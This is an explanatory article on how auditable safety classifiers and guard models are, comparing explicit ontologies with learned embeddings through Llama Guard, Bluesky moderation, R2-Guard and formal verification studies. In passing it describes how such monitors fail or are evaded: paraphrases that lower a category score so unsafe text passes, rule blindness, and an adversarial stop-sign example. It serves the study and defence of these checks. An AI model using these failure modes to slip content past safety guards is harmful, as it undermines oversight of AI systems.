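# Safety Classifiers Built on Explicit Ontologies or on Learned Embeddings: Which Can Be Audited?

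## The two ways to build a content check, and what it means to audit one

A content policy is a written statement of what people may post on a platform or what an AI system may write. A content check is software that takes a text and returns a verdict under such a policy, usually "allowed" or "not allowed". Social media companies run content checks on posts, and AI companies run them on users' messages to a chatbot and its answers. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a broader term, content moderation, for a platform's work of detecting, identifying and addressing information that conflicts with its terms and conditions (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, 2026).

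Many policies target harm, such as threats or instructions for making weapons, but others concern only subject matter. A topic-boundary check decides whether a request falls within the subjects the operator built the system for, so a harmless request can fail it. For instance, a tax office may not want its assistant to discuss medicine. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating in the game.

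Developers can build a content check from explicit written categories, definitions and rules, which anyone with access can read, or they can train a model on examples so that it learns the boundary between allowed and disallowed content. The choice matters to outsiders who have to judge the check, such as a regulator, a researcher, or a user whose post was removed. A check is auditable to the extent that these outsiders can trace a decision to a stated rule, confirm that the rule caused it, and predict the effect of changing the rule.

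### The vocabulary

A taxonomy is a list of categories, usually in levels, with a definition for each. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, wrote one that many later systems borrow. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) sets out 13 hazard categories. "Hazard" here means a source of possible harm, as defined in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which uses "harm" for the bad outcome itself and "risk" for the potential for that outcome, including its likelihood and severity. The MLCommons category Non-Violent Crimes has six subcategories, one of which covers the sale, purchase or use of illegal or regulated items and includes an entry for dangerous substances.

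The scheme also has notes on what each category excludes and how to settle overlaps. For example, a response that merely describes a violent crime falls outside Violent Crimes, and violence against oneself goes under Suicide & Self-Harm. MLCommons states that the taxonomy does not cover every possible hazard.

An ontology is a taxonomy that also states relations and rules between its categories, so that a program can derive conclusions nobody wrote down individually. The overlap notes do a little of this. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating posts that combine text and images, goes much further. It splits content policies into atomic rules, each with one separable condition, and records whether a rule acts independently, gates another rule, shifts its threshold or overrides it. For example, a policy might ban nudity but exempt medical teaching material. A plain list would leave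 these two rules unconnected, but if the exemption is recorded as overriding the ban, a program can conclude that an anatomical drawing may stay up.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. Each link has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "oil change, is a kind of, car maintenance".

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A learned classifier gets its decision boundary from thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI says a traditional classifier of this kind "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common.

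A guard model is a separate model that labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system as allowed or not. With a policy-conditioned guard, the operator supplies the written policy each time the guard judges a text.

### One message through both designs

Suppose a cooking website runs a chat assistant whose policy bars questions about cars. A visitor asks, "How do I change the oil in my hatchback?" The question is harmless but off topic.

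The explicit design first maps raw text to an entry in the structure. For example, a program finds "change" and "oil" close together and matches them to the entry "oil change". The site's knowledge graph links oil changes to car maintenance and car maintenance to cars. The policy bars the category "cars", so the program blocks the message. Anyone can trace the decision from phrase to entry to category to rule.

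The same route also blocks "How do I change the oil in my deep fryer?", which a cooking site ought to answer. And "My hatchback is due for a service" gets through if nobody entered "hatchback" or "service". A miss like this exposes a coverage gap, which is content that falls under the policy but that no entry, rule or training example covers. In both cases the reasoning from entry to verdict is sound, and the error is in the mapping step.

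The learned design uses an embedding model instead of entries. The model turns the message into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the message has the vector (2, 2, 1). The site's staff have labelled another message, "My car needs new brake pads", as off topic, and its vector is (2, 1, 2). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both vectors.

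(2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (√(4+4+1) × √(4+1+4)) = 8 / (3×3) ≈ 0.89

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With a threshold of 0.80, the program blocks the message. "How long should I fry the onions?" has the vector (−1, 2, 2) and scores 4/9, or about 0.44, against the same example, so it passes.

The advantage is that "My hatchback is due for a service" will probably land near the message about brake pads too, although the two share hardly a word. The message about the deep fryer could land on either side of the threshold. None of the numbers in its vector has a name, so the only way to find out is to run the message through the check.

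A full learned classifier replaces the single example with a boundary fitted to all the labelled examples, but it still compares a score with a threshold. Plain cosine similarity is also useful, including for auditors. Singh and colleagues studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes a log of its moderation labels. For each of 336 labelled image posts, they retrieved the most similar unlabelled post from a random sample of 40 million posts. Their annotators judged 36 of the retrieved posts to be unsafe content that Bluesky had missed.

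### Four places for explicit structure

Most working systems combine explicit ontologies with learned embeddings. The explicit structure can appear in four places, and its use to an auditor differs in each.

An explicit ontology can serve only as a set of output labels, from which a learned model picks. This gives different systems a common language. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) takes its categories from a later MLCommons standard on the ground that verdicts based on home-made categories can't be compared across systems or cited. The written categories may also guide the creation of training data. At the gaming platform Roblox, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, gave a language model a policy document defining every category and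 had it write prompts designed to provoke violations. They then used those prompts to help train a guard.

The structure can also be a matching list, like the cooking site's entries. Similarly, developers using NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit write topic boundaries by hand, such as an instruction not to discuss medical topics. Nandwana and colleagues note that such rules give fine control over a conversation but do not learn or generalise to complicated taxonomies.

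Bluesky's automatic image labelling uses a further arrangement, in which explicit rules are applied to learned scores. A commercial service called Hive runs learned vision models on each image and returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual categories. Bluesky's own rule engine, Automod, then converts the scores into labels. A self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. For sexual content, the rules check for pornography, then sexual material, then nudity, and stop at the first that applies. Bluesky published the file containing these rules and thresholds in April 2024, and may have changed them since. When Singh and colleagues ran the published version on the 336 labelled posts, it flagged 311 of them.

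Finally, the structure can be policy text that a model takes as input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and a piece of content together, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. In Mozilla.ai's software, according to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the written policy becomes the system message and the reply ends in the word VIOLATION or SAFE. An operator can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to its internal reasoning model.

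### The Llama Guard categories

Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, makes its categories explicit in two of these places, the output labels and the policy text, but the decision is learned.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version of *Llama Guard* around six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. They say any such guard needs a taxonomy, whose categories become the classifier's classes, and guidelines that separate allowed from disallowed content within each category. Meta's in-house experts then labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and three quarters of these were used for training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta switched to the 13 MLCommons hazards for Llama Guard 3. Meta itself added the fourteenth category in the current list,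 according to NVIDIA's page on Llama Guard 4. Such schemes keep changing, and MLCommons' own later benchmark, *AILuminate*, has 12 categories.

The categories are coded S1 to S14. The first four cover violent crimes (S1), non-violent crimes (S2), sex-related crimes (S3) and the sexual exploitation of children (S4). The next five cover defamation (S5), specialized advice on money, medicine or law (S6), privacy (S7), intellectual property (S8) and weapons of mass destruction, such as nerve gas (S9). The rest cover hate (S10), suicide and self-harm (S11), erotica (S12), false information about how elections work (S13) and attempts to use a system's code-running tool to attack it (S14).

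Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for presenting these categories to the model. An opening line states the task and whether to judge the user's message or the AI system's. The categories follow between two marker lines, then the conversation, then an instruction on how to format the answer. The model replies "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Operators may supply the category names alone or with full descriptions, and they may rewrite the descriptions to suit their product.

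A language model, with 12 billion parameters in the case of Llama Guard 4, takes the list as input and outputs the code. No explicit rule connects a phrase to S9. Inan and colleagues tried to train their model to follow the list. In some training examples they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A guard that had learned this perfectly would stop flagging a question about explosives as soon as the operator deleted the weapons category, but an auditor has to test whether a given guard does so. Inan and colleagues do not claim that the model covers their policy perfectly.

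The software around a guard can further limit what an auditor sees. With the first Llama Guard, an auditor can get a score from the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its output. Mozilla.ai's interface to Llama Guard 3, described on its page *Llama Guard*, returns the verdict and the codes but no score, so anyone using it cannot tell a close call from a clear one.

### Counting errors

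Measuring how well any of these designs performs requires a set of texts that people have already judged. Singh and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 Bluesky posts from 2025. Two of the researchers judged each post by Bluesky's published policy, and a third broke ties.

| | Bluesky labelled it | Bluesky did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judged it unsafe | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Annotators judged it safe | 0 | 973 | 973 |

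Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, here 6 out of 6, or 1.00. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the check flagged, here 6 out of 27, or 0.22. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the check flagged, here 0 out of 973. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which comes to 0.36. It is low when either precision or recall is low, so a check that misses most unsafe texts gets a low F1 even if everything it flags is unsafe.

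Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, is a poor measure of a content check when violations are rare. Bluesky's accuracy on this sample is 97.9%, but a check that never flagged anything would have scored 97.3%.

Six flagged posts are too few to establish perfect precision, and 27 unsafe ones give only a rough figure for recall. In a separate sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm, the annotators agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Of the 27 unsafe posts, Bluesky caught 6 of the 10 that fell under labels it applies automatically, and none of the 17 that fell under labels moderators apply by hand, mostly after someone reports a post.

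Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. Of the 36 missed image posts from the similarity search, 22 had scored at least 0.55 in a category that Bluesky's rules use, but were still below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but also produced more false alarms.

### Five properties that an auditor can test

Error rates show how often a check goes wrong, but an auditor needs more than that to work out why it goes wrong and what would fix it. It helps to divide auditability into five properties, since a system can have some of them and lack the others.

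A verdict should be traceable to a rule. The cooking site's word list easily meets this standard, while a bare similarity score does not. Policy-conditioned guards meet it only partly, because they can cite the wrong rule. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained guards that take a policy as a list of labelled rules and return the labels of the violated ones. On 1,000 test cases, half of them violations, their largest model gave the right yes-or-no answer 89.5% of the time and exactly the right set of rules 77.1% of the time. It caught 411 of the 500 violations but returned the complete and correct list of rules for only 287 of those. In about three in ten catches, therefore, the list omitted a violated rule or included one that was not violated. The model also writes an explanation, but Feng and colleagues do not present it as a verified account of how the model reached its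 answer.

A check can cite the correct rule even when that rule didn't cause the verdict. An auditor can test for this by keeping the text fixed, changing the rule, and seeing whether the verdict changes accordingly. The word list passes easily, because deleting the entry for oil changes removes the block. A trained guard can fail badly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) defines "rule blindness" as a verdict staying the same when the governing rule is removed or replaced, and reports it even in a guard that cited the right clause 91 to 95% of the time.

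An auditor should be able to inspect what a check covers. Automod's rules use only some of Hive's scores, so a high score in any other category has no effect. This accounts for the remaining 14 of the 36 missed image posts, in which no score that the rules use came near its threshold but a category outside the rules scored 0.80 or more. Anyone could have found the unused categories by comparing Hive's list of categories with Bluesky's rule file, without looking at any posts. Whether those categories should trigger a label is a separate policy question. A learned classifier has no such file, so an auditor has to search for gaps with test texts and finds only the ones those texts happen to reveal.

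An edit should have a predictable effect, and in some rule systems one can prove from the design that it will. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system in which every rule can only refuse or stop a request, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter. Lowering a threshold works the same way, since any score above the old threshold is also above the new one. But an ontology with overrides loses this guarantee, because a new exemption may unblock content its editor never had in mind. Editing a learned classifier requires new labels and retraining, which can change verdicts on unrelated texts. Editing a policy-conditioned guard takes a minute, but someone then has to measure the effect.

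The last property is that the same input gives the same result. *VEPA* (2026), on formal rules for AI agents, derives that its rule system gives the same decision each time for any event the policy covers, once the program has parsed the event into the system's fixed terms. If that parsing relies on a language model, results can still vary. Language models often pick their words partly at random, and *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) found that this made model-based checks less reliable across repeated runs, while a rule-based guard did not vary.

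Learned checks can be repeatable too. An embedding model with fixed weights will give the hatchback question the same score of 0.89 today and next year, and operators can switch off the random choice of words in a language model. But a repeatable check can still be brittle, meaning that its verdict changes when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. The cooking site's list always blocks "How do I change the oil in my hatchback?" and always lets through "What's the way to drain and refill a hatchback's engine?"

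## Formal analysis: what rules and proofs can guarantee

Testing a content check on 1,000 texts shows only how it handles those texts. A formal analysis uses the check's equations to derive what it must do with every input of a stated kind. This is useful to auditors because nobody can test every way of asking about an oil change. Researchers have such results for systems that apply rules to learned scores and for classifiers that have no rules. With text, though, the proof usually starts after a learned model has turned the words into numbers, so it doesn't show whether those numbers are right.

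### How R2-Guard combines scores and rules

The last step of *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) is a calculation that anyone can redo by hand. The guard starts with existing learned models, including OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Perspective and Aegis. These models estimate how likely a text is to belong to each of 35 categories, such as self-harm or threats, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another learned score directly estimates whether the text is unsafe.

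Kang and Li then wrote 52 rules. Thirty-five are direct rules, in which one category implies "unsafe". The other 17 are indirect rules, which link categories to each other. For example, sexual content involving minors implies sexual content, and an intent to self-harm implies that the text is not giving self-harm instructions. Every rule has a weight.

A Markov logic network combines the scores and the rules. It treats a rule as a strong hint, so a situation that breaks the rule becomes less probable but not impossible. The network considers every "possible world", meaning every way of marking the categories and "unsafe" as true or false. It gives each world μ a factor:

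F(μ) = ∏ᵢ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[μ obeys rule j])

Here pᵢ is the learned score for item i, and μᵢ is 1 if the world marks that item true and 0 if it marks it false. The product therefore measures how well the world fits the learned scores. The exponential adds up the weights wⱼ of all the rules that the world obeys. The probability that the text is unsafe is the share of the total that belongs to worlds marked unsafe:

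P(unsafe) = (sum of F over worlds where "unsafe" is true) / (sum of F over all worlds)

### One rule, worked through

In an example with a single category, the rule is that the category implies "unsafe", with weight 2. The learned models give the text 0.8 for the category and 0.4 for "unsafe". The rule multiplies the fit of each world that satisfies it by e², or about 7.39. A world where the category is false also satisfies the rule, because the rule applies only when the category is true.

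| Category | Unsafe | Fit to the scores | Rule | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | obeyed | 2.36 |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | broken | 0.48 |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | obeyed | 0.59 |
| false | false | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | obeyed | 0.89 |

The two unsafe worlds add up to 2.95 out of 4.32, so the probability that the text is unsafe is about 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard blocks the text, which would have passed on its learned "unsafe" score of 0.4 alone. Kang and Li want the network to catch cases like this. In their own example, about a distressed woman who wants to hurt herself, none of the learned scores reached 0.5, and the network raised the result from 0.48 to 0.63.

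If someone rewords the text and the category model scores the paraphrase only 0.1, the result drops to about 0.42 and the text passes, even though its meaning and the rule haven't changed. Increasing the rule's weight would not help, because even an infinite weight gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.43. If the category score falls to 0, the rule has no effect at any weight.

In R2-Guard, the category models are the mapping step. The rules act only on the scores these models produce, so errors in those scores carry over into the rules' results. MetaTox, a toxicity detector built on a knowledge graph, has the same dependence because it relies on a learned mapping from text to graph.

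### What the formula guarantees

Once the scores are fixed, an auditor can establish much about R2-Guard without testing it on any text. Adding a direct rule with a positive weight can never lower the unsafe probability, because every world marked unsafe satisfies the new rule and gets the full multiplier, while some worlds marked safe violate it. An auditor can also measure exactly how much a rule contributed to a verdict by deleting the rule and recomputing the result from the same scores.

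The effects of indirect rules are harder to predict. Suppose two categories, "self-harm intent" and "self-harm", each have a direct rule of weight 2, and the unsafe score is 0.4. Suppose we then add an indirect rule, also of weight 2, that the first implies the second. If the models give 0.8 for intent and 0.2 for self-harm, the new rule lowers the result from 0.72 to 0.62, because it discounts the high intent score. If both scores are 0.9, it raises the result slightly, from 0.93 to 0.94. Someone editing the rule file could easily miss that adding a rule about self-harm makes the guard less strict for some texts. The effect can still be computed for any given set of scores.

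Readers can also dispute the written rules in a way they cannot dispute a trained boundary. Under one rule, profanity as Aegis defines it implies harassment, but plenty of swearing harasses nobody. Under another, self-harm content as Llama Guard defines it is not sexual content, though a text could contain both. The network can allow such exceptions because its rules are not binding, but someone reading the list can find them in minutes and ask for a change.

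The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because n items give 2ⁿ worlds. For 35 categories plus "unsafe", that is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Kang and Li reduce this with a probabilistic circuit, which computes probabilities through layers of sums and products. They draw a graph in which each rule between two categories is a link, and a clustering algorithm splits the graph into groups of closely linked categories. The program then applies the Markov logic calculation to one group at a time and carries the "unsafe" probability forward to the next. Seven groups of five categories, each with "unsafe" added, would need only 7 × 2⁶, or 448, worlds.

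The shortcut loses no accuracy if no rule crosses from one group to another, because the factors for separate groups multiply. It leaves out any rule that does cross groups. Kang and Li measured the same average accuracy for the circuit as for the full network, with times of 0.006 and 0.112 seconds per text. Llama Guard, one of the models that supply the scores, takes more than a second.

### How much of the improvement comes from the rules?

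Kang and Li tested R2-Guard on six sets of safe and unsafe texts. They measured AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. A value of 1 means that every unsafe text scored higher than every safe one. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks texts, but not how well it performs at the threshold an operator picks.

The main baseline, which Kang and Li call an ensemble, uses the same learned models and takes the highest category score as the verdict. Kang and Li created one of the six test sets, TwinSafety, which consists of pairs of prompts that differ by a few words, such as a question about killing everyone with knives in the video game Counter-Strike and the same question about a village.

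| Method | Average AUPRC, six sets | AUPRC on TwinSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis alone (permissive version) | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Highest score from the learned models | 0.833 | 0.642 |
| Direct rules only | 0.841 | 0.661 |
| Indirect rules only | 0.436 | 0.534 |
| Direct and indirect rules | 0.882 | 0.780 |

R2-Guard's average gain over the ensemble is 0.049, but the ensemble is a weak baseline because it uses the highest score from any of its models. One model that scores too high can decide the verdict, and the ensemble compares scores from different companies' models as if they shared a scale. On TwinSafety, the ensemble did much worse than Aegis, one of its own members. Nearly half of the average gain comes from that test set, where R2-Guard beat Aegis by only 0.007.

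Even if an operator could pick the best learned model for each test set, the average score, based on the published figures, would be 0.855, which is 0.027 below R2-Guard's. So combining the models does help, but it is unclear whether the combination has to be logical. An obvious alternative is a weighted sum of the same scores, with the weights fitted to labelled examples, but Kang and Li's tables do not include one. They do include a logic tensor network, which approximates logical rules with arithmetic and averaged 0.835.

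Direct rules alone are close to a weighted sum, because each changes the log-odds that the text is unsafe by an amount that depends only on its category's score. They improved on the ensemble by only 0.008. Most of the gain came when Kang and Li added the 17 indirect rules, which raised the average from 0.841 to 0.882 with the learned scores unchanged. This is the best evidence that the links between categories matter, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which an indirect rule discounts a high score that a related category doesn't support. A test with false rules in place of the true ones would help show whether the gain depends on the rules' content.

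The exact weights seem to matter little. On OpenAI's test set, setting every weight to 0, which switches the rules off, gives 0.854, while any fixed weight from 5 to 1,000 gives between 0.922 and 0.931. Kang and Li can also fit the weights to randomly generated scores, counting an imaginary text as unsafe if any category exceeds 0.5. Operators then don't have to label texts, as they would to fit a weighted sum, but weights fitted this way contain no evidence about real texts.

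*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) addresses a similar question about baselines for guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. It compares guards built on the same base model, with and without written reasoning, and finds no measurable gain in accuracy from the reasoning. The reasoning changed the guard's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and required roughly 100 times as much computation. The paper recommends making such same-base comparisons standard, and R2-Guard should likewise be tested with and without its rules.

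Kang and Li's results also confirm how much the rules depend on the models beneath them. When Perspective was the only source of category scores, adding the rules raised AUPRC from 0.778 to 0.788. OpenAI's model reached 0.870 without rules. Kang and Li also report strong resistance to prompts rewritten to evade detection, but that test set held only unsafe prompts, so a guard that blocked every prompt, safe or not, would have scored perfectly.

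### Guarantees that assume good scores

If the mapping step is the weak point, one response is to bound how far its scores can move. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) first bound how much each learned model's score can change when an attacker slightly alters the input. They then work out how much the reasoning step's final output can change if all the scores stay within those bounds.

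In the single-rule example, suppose someone has proved that no small alteration can move the category score outside the range from 0.7 to 0.9. The result rises with the category score, so it must stay between 0.63 and 0.75, and no such alteration can bring it below the threshold of 0.5. This guarantee covers only alterations that keep the category score within the proven range, which excludes the paraphrase that moved the score from 0.8 to 0.1.

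Researchers can prove such ranges for images because small changes to a grid of pixels can be measured numerically, but sentences have no equivalent measure. In an experiment on news about stocks, Yang and colleagues instead assumed that an attack could shift each model's confidence by at most 0.5. Under that assumption, they could certify almost every output, but the missed paraphrase shifted the score by 0.7, which exceeds that limit. They also proved that certifying the reasoning step is, in general, at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of items grows.

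*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same mathematics as R2-Guard to classify images, and proves that learned models with rules do better than a single model. In its example, the main model classifies a doctored speed limit sign as a stop sign with probability 0.9, while another model gives an octagonal shape a probability of 0. The rule that stop signs are octagonal then lowers the stop sign's probability to 0.55 if the rule has a weight of 2, and to 0.31 if it has a weight of 3. The theorem holds only if the models that detect shapes and other features have "non-trivial" utility, meaning they are of some real use. If the attack had also fooled the octagon model, the rule would not have lowered the probability. For a content check, the corresponding assumption is that the category models recognise their categories, which is usually what an auditor wants to find out.

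### Correct verdicts from wrong categories

A mapping error can also stay hidden because the verdict is correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys this problem, known as "reasoning shortcuts". In its example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, but developers train its network only on whether stopping was correct. The network may then learn a "red light" signal that also fires for pedestrians. The car stops whenever it should, and its training error is zero, but its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian is that the light was red.

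The fault becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will then drive on in an emergency even when a pedestrian is on the street. Content policies also gain exceptions. A check that confuses threats with sexual content gives correct verdicts as long as the policy bans both. If the operator exempts sexual content in medical teaching material, the check may start letting threats through.

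*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, the rule "pedestrian or red light, so stop" gives the same verdict if its two conditions are swapped. The 35 direct rules in R2-Guard have the same form, since in each one a single category implies "unsafe". Overall accuracy would therefore be a poor test of whether the categories such a system has learned match their names.

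Shortcuts arise when training never checks the categories directly. The better argument that R2-Guard avoids them is that it takes its scores from models that other developers had already trained to recognise particular categories. Kang and Li instead argue that it avoids them because it reasons with an explicit probabilistic graph, whereas other systems approximate logic with arithmetic. But the systems that Marconato and colleagues describe as vulnerable include some built on exact probabilistic logic, and they hold that a change of architecture cannot remove the problem by itself. An auditor can and should test R2-Guard's category models one category at a time, because a trace from verdict to rule to category is only as informative as the category label.

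### Proving something about a learned classifier

Formal analysis is also possible for classifiers without rules. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guard classifiers on top of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked whether each classifier was guaranteed to flag everything within a defined region of harmful content.

To define the region, they ran 10,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, through the classifier and recorded the vector it produced for each one just before the final scoring step. They then drew a box around these vectors, rotating it so that its sides follow the directions in which the vectors spread out most. The rotation makes the box fit more tightly without changing any scores.

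The final step multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum z to a score between 0 and 1. A larger z always gives a larger score. The lowest score in the box must therefore be at one of its corners, and finding that corner takes a single pass through the numbers. Where the weight is positive the corner has the smallest value that the box allows, and where it is negative the largest:

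z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of the box for number i, wᵢ is the weight and b is the constant. If the score at z_min is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box, including untested points.

In the earlier cooking website example, the question about the hatchback had the vector (2, 2, 1) and the message about brake pads had (2, 1, 2). Adding a question about tyres at (1, 2, 2) gives a box in which each number runs from 1 to 2. With weights of 2, −1 and 1 and a constant of −1.5, the three messages score 0.82, 0.97 and 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks them all. But at the lowest-scoring corner of the box, (1, 2, 1), z is 2 − 2 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so the proof fails even though no known message lies there. With a constant of −0.5, that corner scores 0.62 and the proof succeeds for the whole box.

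The proof failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of similar vectors. Each classifier would score some points inside the harmful region as acceptable.

A failure of this kind might come from an empty corner, as in the example, so Kezins and colleagues checked the statements themselves. Some of the 10,000 scored far below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (0.80). The gaps are therefore real, but ordinary testing had already found them by running the statements through the classifier. A box that contains a known miss can never pass. The method would have added more if a box had passed, because no amount of testing can check every point in a region.

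Kezins and colleagues also tried a less strict method. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lay above the classifier's threshold. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, 90% lay above it for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%.

The 100% figure describes the fitted curve, which smooths over a miss by BERT. At least one of the 10,000 toxic statements scored below even the lower threshold, at 0.070. The certificate also covers only the harmful side, so a classifier that flagged everything would qualify for it too. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, BERT at the lower threshold caught all the harmful ones but also flagged 59 of the harmless ones.

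### Why a verified region is not a verified policy

A successful proof for one of these boxes would establish that the last step of the classifier flags every vector in the box. To conclude that the classifier enforces a policy, one would also have to know that texts that violate the policy produce vectors inside the box and that permitted texts do not.

Llama, the largest model, did poorly on the first condition. Kezins and colleagues built a box for it from 9,900 toxic statements and tested the box on 100 more from the same collection. Only 23% of the new statements fell inside, because Llama's vectors for toxic statements are so widely scattered. Yet Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers in ordinary testing, classifying 98.5% of the 200 test texts correctly. Kezins and colleagues also point out that kinds of harm absent from the collection, such as privacy violations, get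 no certificate. The proof covers only the final scoring step, not the much larger network that produces the vectors.

The samples that define the region also reflect a policy judgement. In one of the "harmful" exchanges that went undetected, the user lists sexist generalisations and the reply is an irrelevant one about news articles from Philadelphia. A policy on what users may write would probably cover this exchange, but a policy on what the AI system may write might not. The exchange counts as harmful in the formal analysis because it is labelled that way in the collection.

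*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the meaning of sentences. The study covers two filters that resemble topic-boundary checks. One recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may have to decline. The other recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. Casadio and colleagues turned each sentence into a vector with an existing embedding model and trained a small classifier on the vectors. They drew a small box around each known question and a set of automatic rewordings of it, then used a verification program to try to prove that the classifier labelled every point in the box correctly.

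The program did fairly well on medical questions. With the best settings, it verified 73% of the boxes, which contained 71% of 15,530 reworded questions. For questions about whether the system is a machine, it verified only 22% of the boxes, which contained 22% of the rewordings, so most of the many ways people can ask that question got no guarantee.

A verified box can also contain sentences from the wrong class, and the proof then guarantees that they will be misclassified. On the cooking website, the question about changing the oil in a deep fryer might land in a box drawn around car questions, and the site would always block it. Casadio and colleagues measured how often this happened by testing their boxes against reworded sentences from the opposite class. At worst, 3 boxes in 3,400 contained one, and none of the medical boxes did. The main weakness of the guarantees in these tests was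 how many questions they left out.

The rewordings were less reliable than that figure suggests. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to check a sample. The annotators judged that 70% to 88% of the rewordings written by a language model still belonged to the original class, depending on the annotator and the topic, but they often disagreed about which ones. A program cannot settle this by inspecting the vectors, because an arbitrary point in a box cannot be converted back into a sentence.

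Size is another obstacle. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best general verification programs can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while BERT has about 110 million and current language models have billions. They therefore propose verifying a small filter and placing it in front of the large model, so that certain questions always get a fixed, rule-based answer. For a question like "Are you a robot?", an operator could guarantee a truthful reply to every wording inside the verified boxes. Casadio and colleagues also wonder whether "what is your favorite food" should trigger the disclosure that the system is a robot. Whoever writes the policy has to decide that, because a verification program could certify a filter built on either answer.

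## Benchmark comparisons: word lists, knowledge graphs and trained models

Only a test on real posts can show how many texts never reach any rule, since a proof covers only what a rule does with the texts that reach it. Researchers have run such tests on word lists, knowledge graphs and trained models, mostly with hate speech. Used alone, the explicit lists often miss most of the hateful posts. They do better when combined with a language model that also judges every text, although the results then depend heavily on what the system does when no entry matches.

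BullySpace, a knowledge base from MIT, was an early attempt to go beyond word matching. Dinakar, Jones and colleagues had already trained several classifiers on YouTube comments that attacked people's sexuality, race or intelligence (*Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation of Cyberbullying*, 2012). These classifiers worked from the words in a comment, so they recognised open abuse but missed remarks such as "she will be good at pressing my shirt", which is insulting only to a reader who knows the stereotype.

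BullySpace listed stereotypes as facts. It held more than 200 statements, such as "lipstick is used by girls", which the researchers based on bullying posts from Formspring, a social network popular with teenagers. They merged these with ConceptNet, a far larger graph of everyday knowledge, turned the result into a table of concepts and properties, and compressed the table until each concept was a vector of 100 numbers. To judge a comment, the program measured how close its concepts were to "good", "bad", "boy" and "girl". A comment asking someone called Brandon which beauty salon he had visited was much closer to "girl", which made it worth reviewing if Brandon was a boy.

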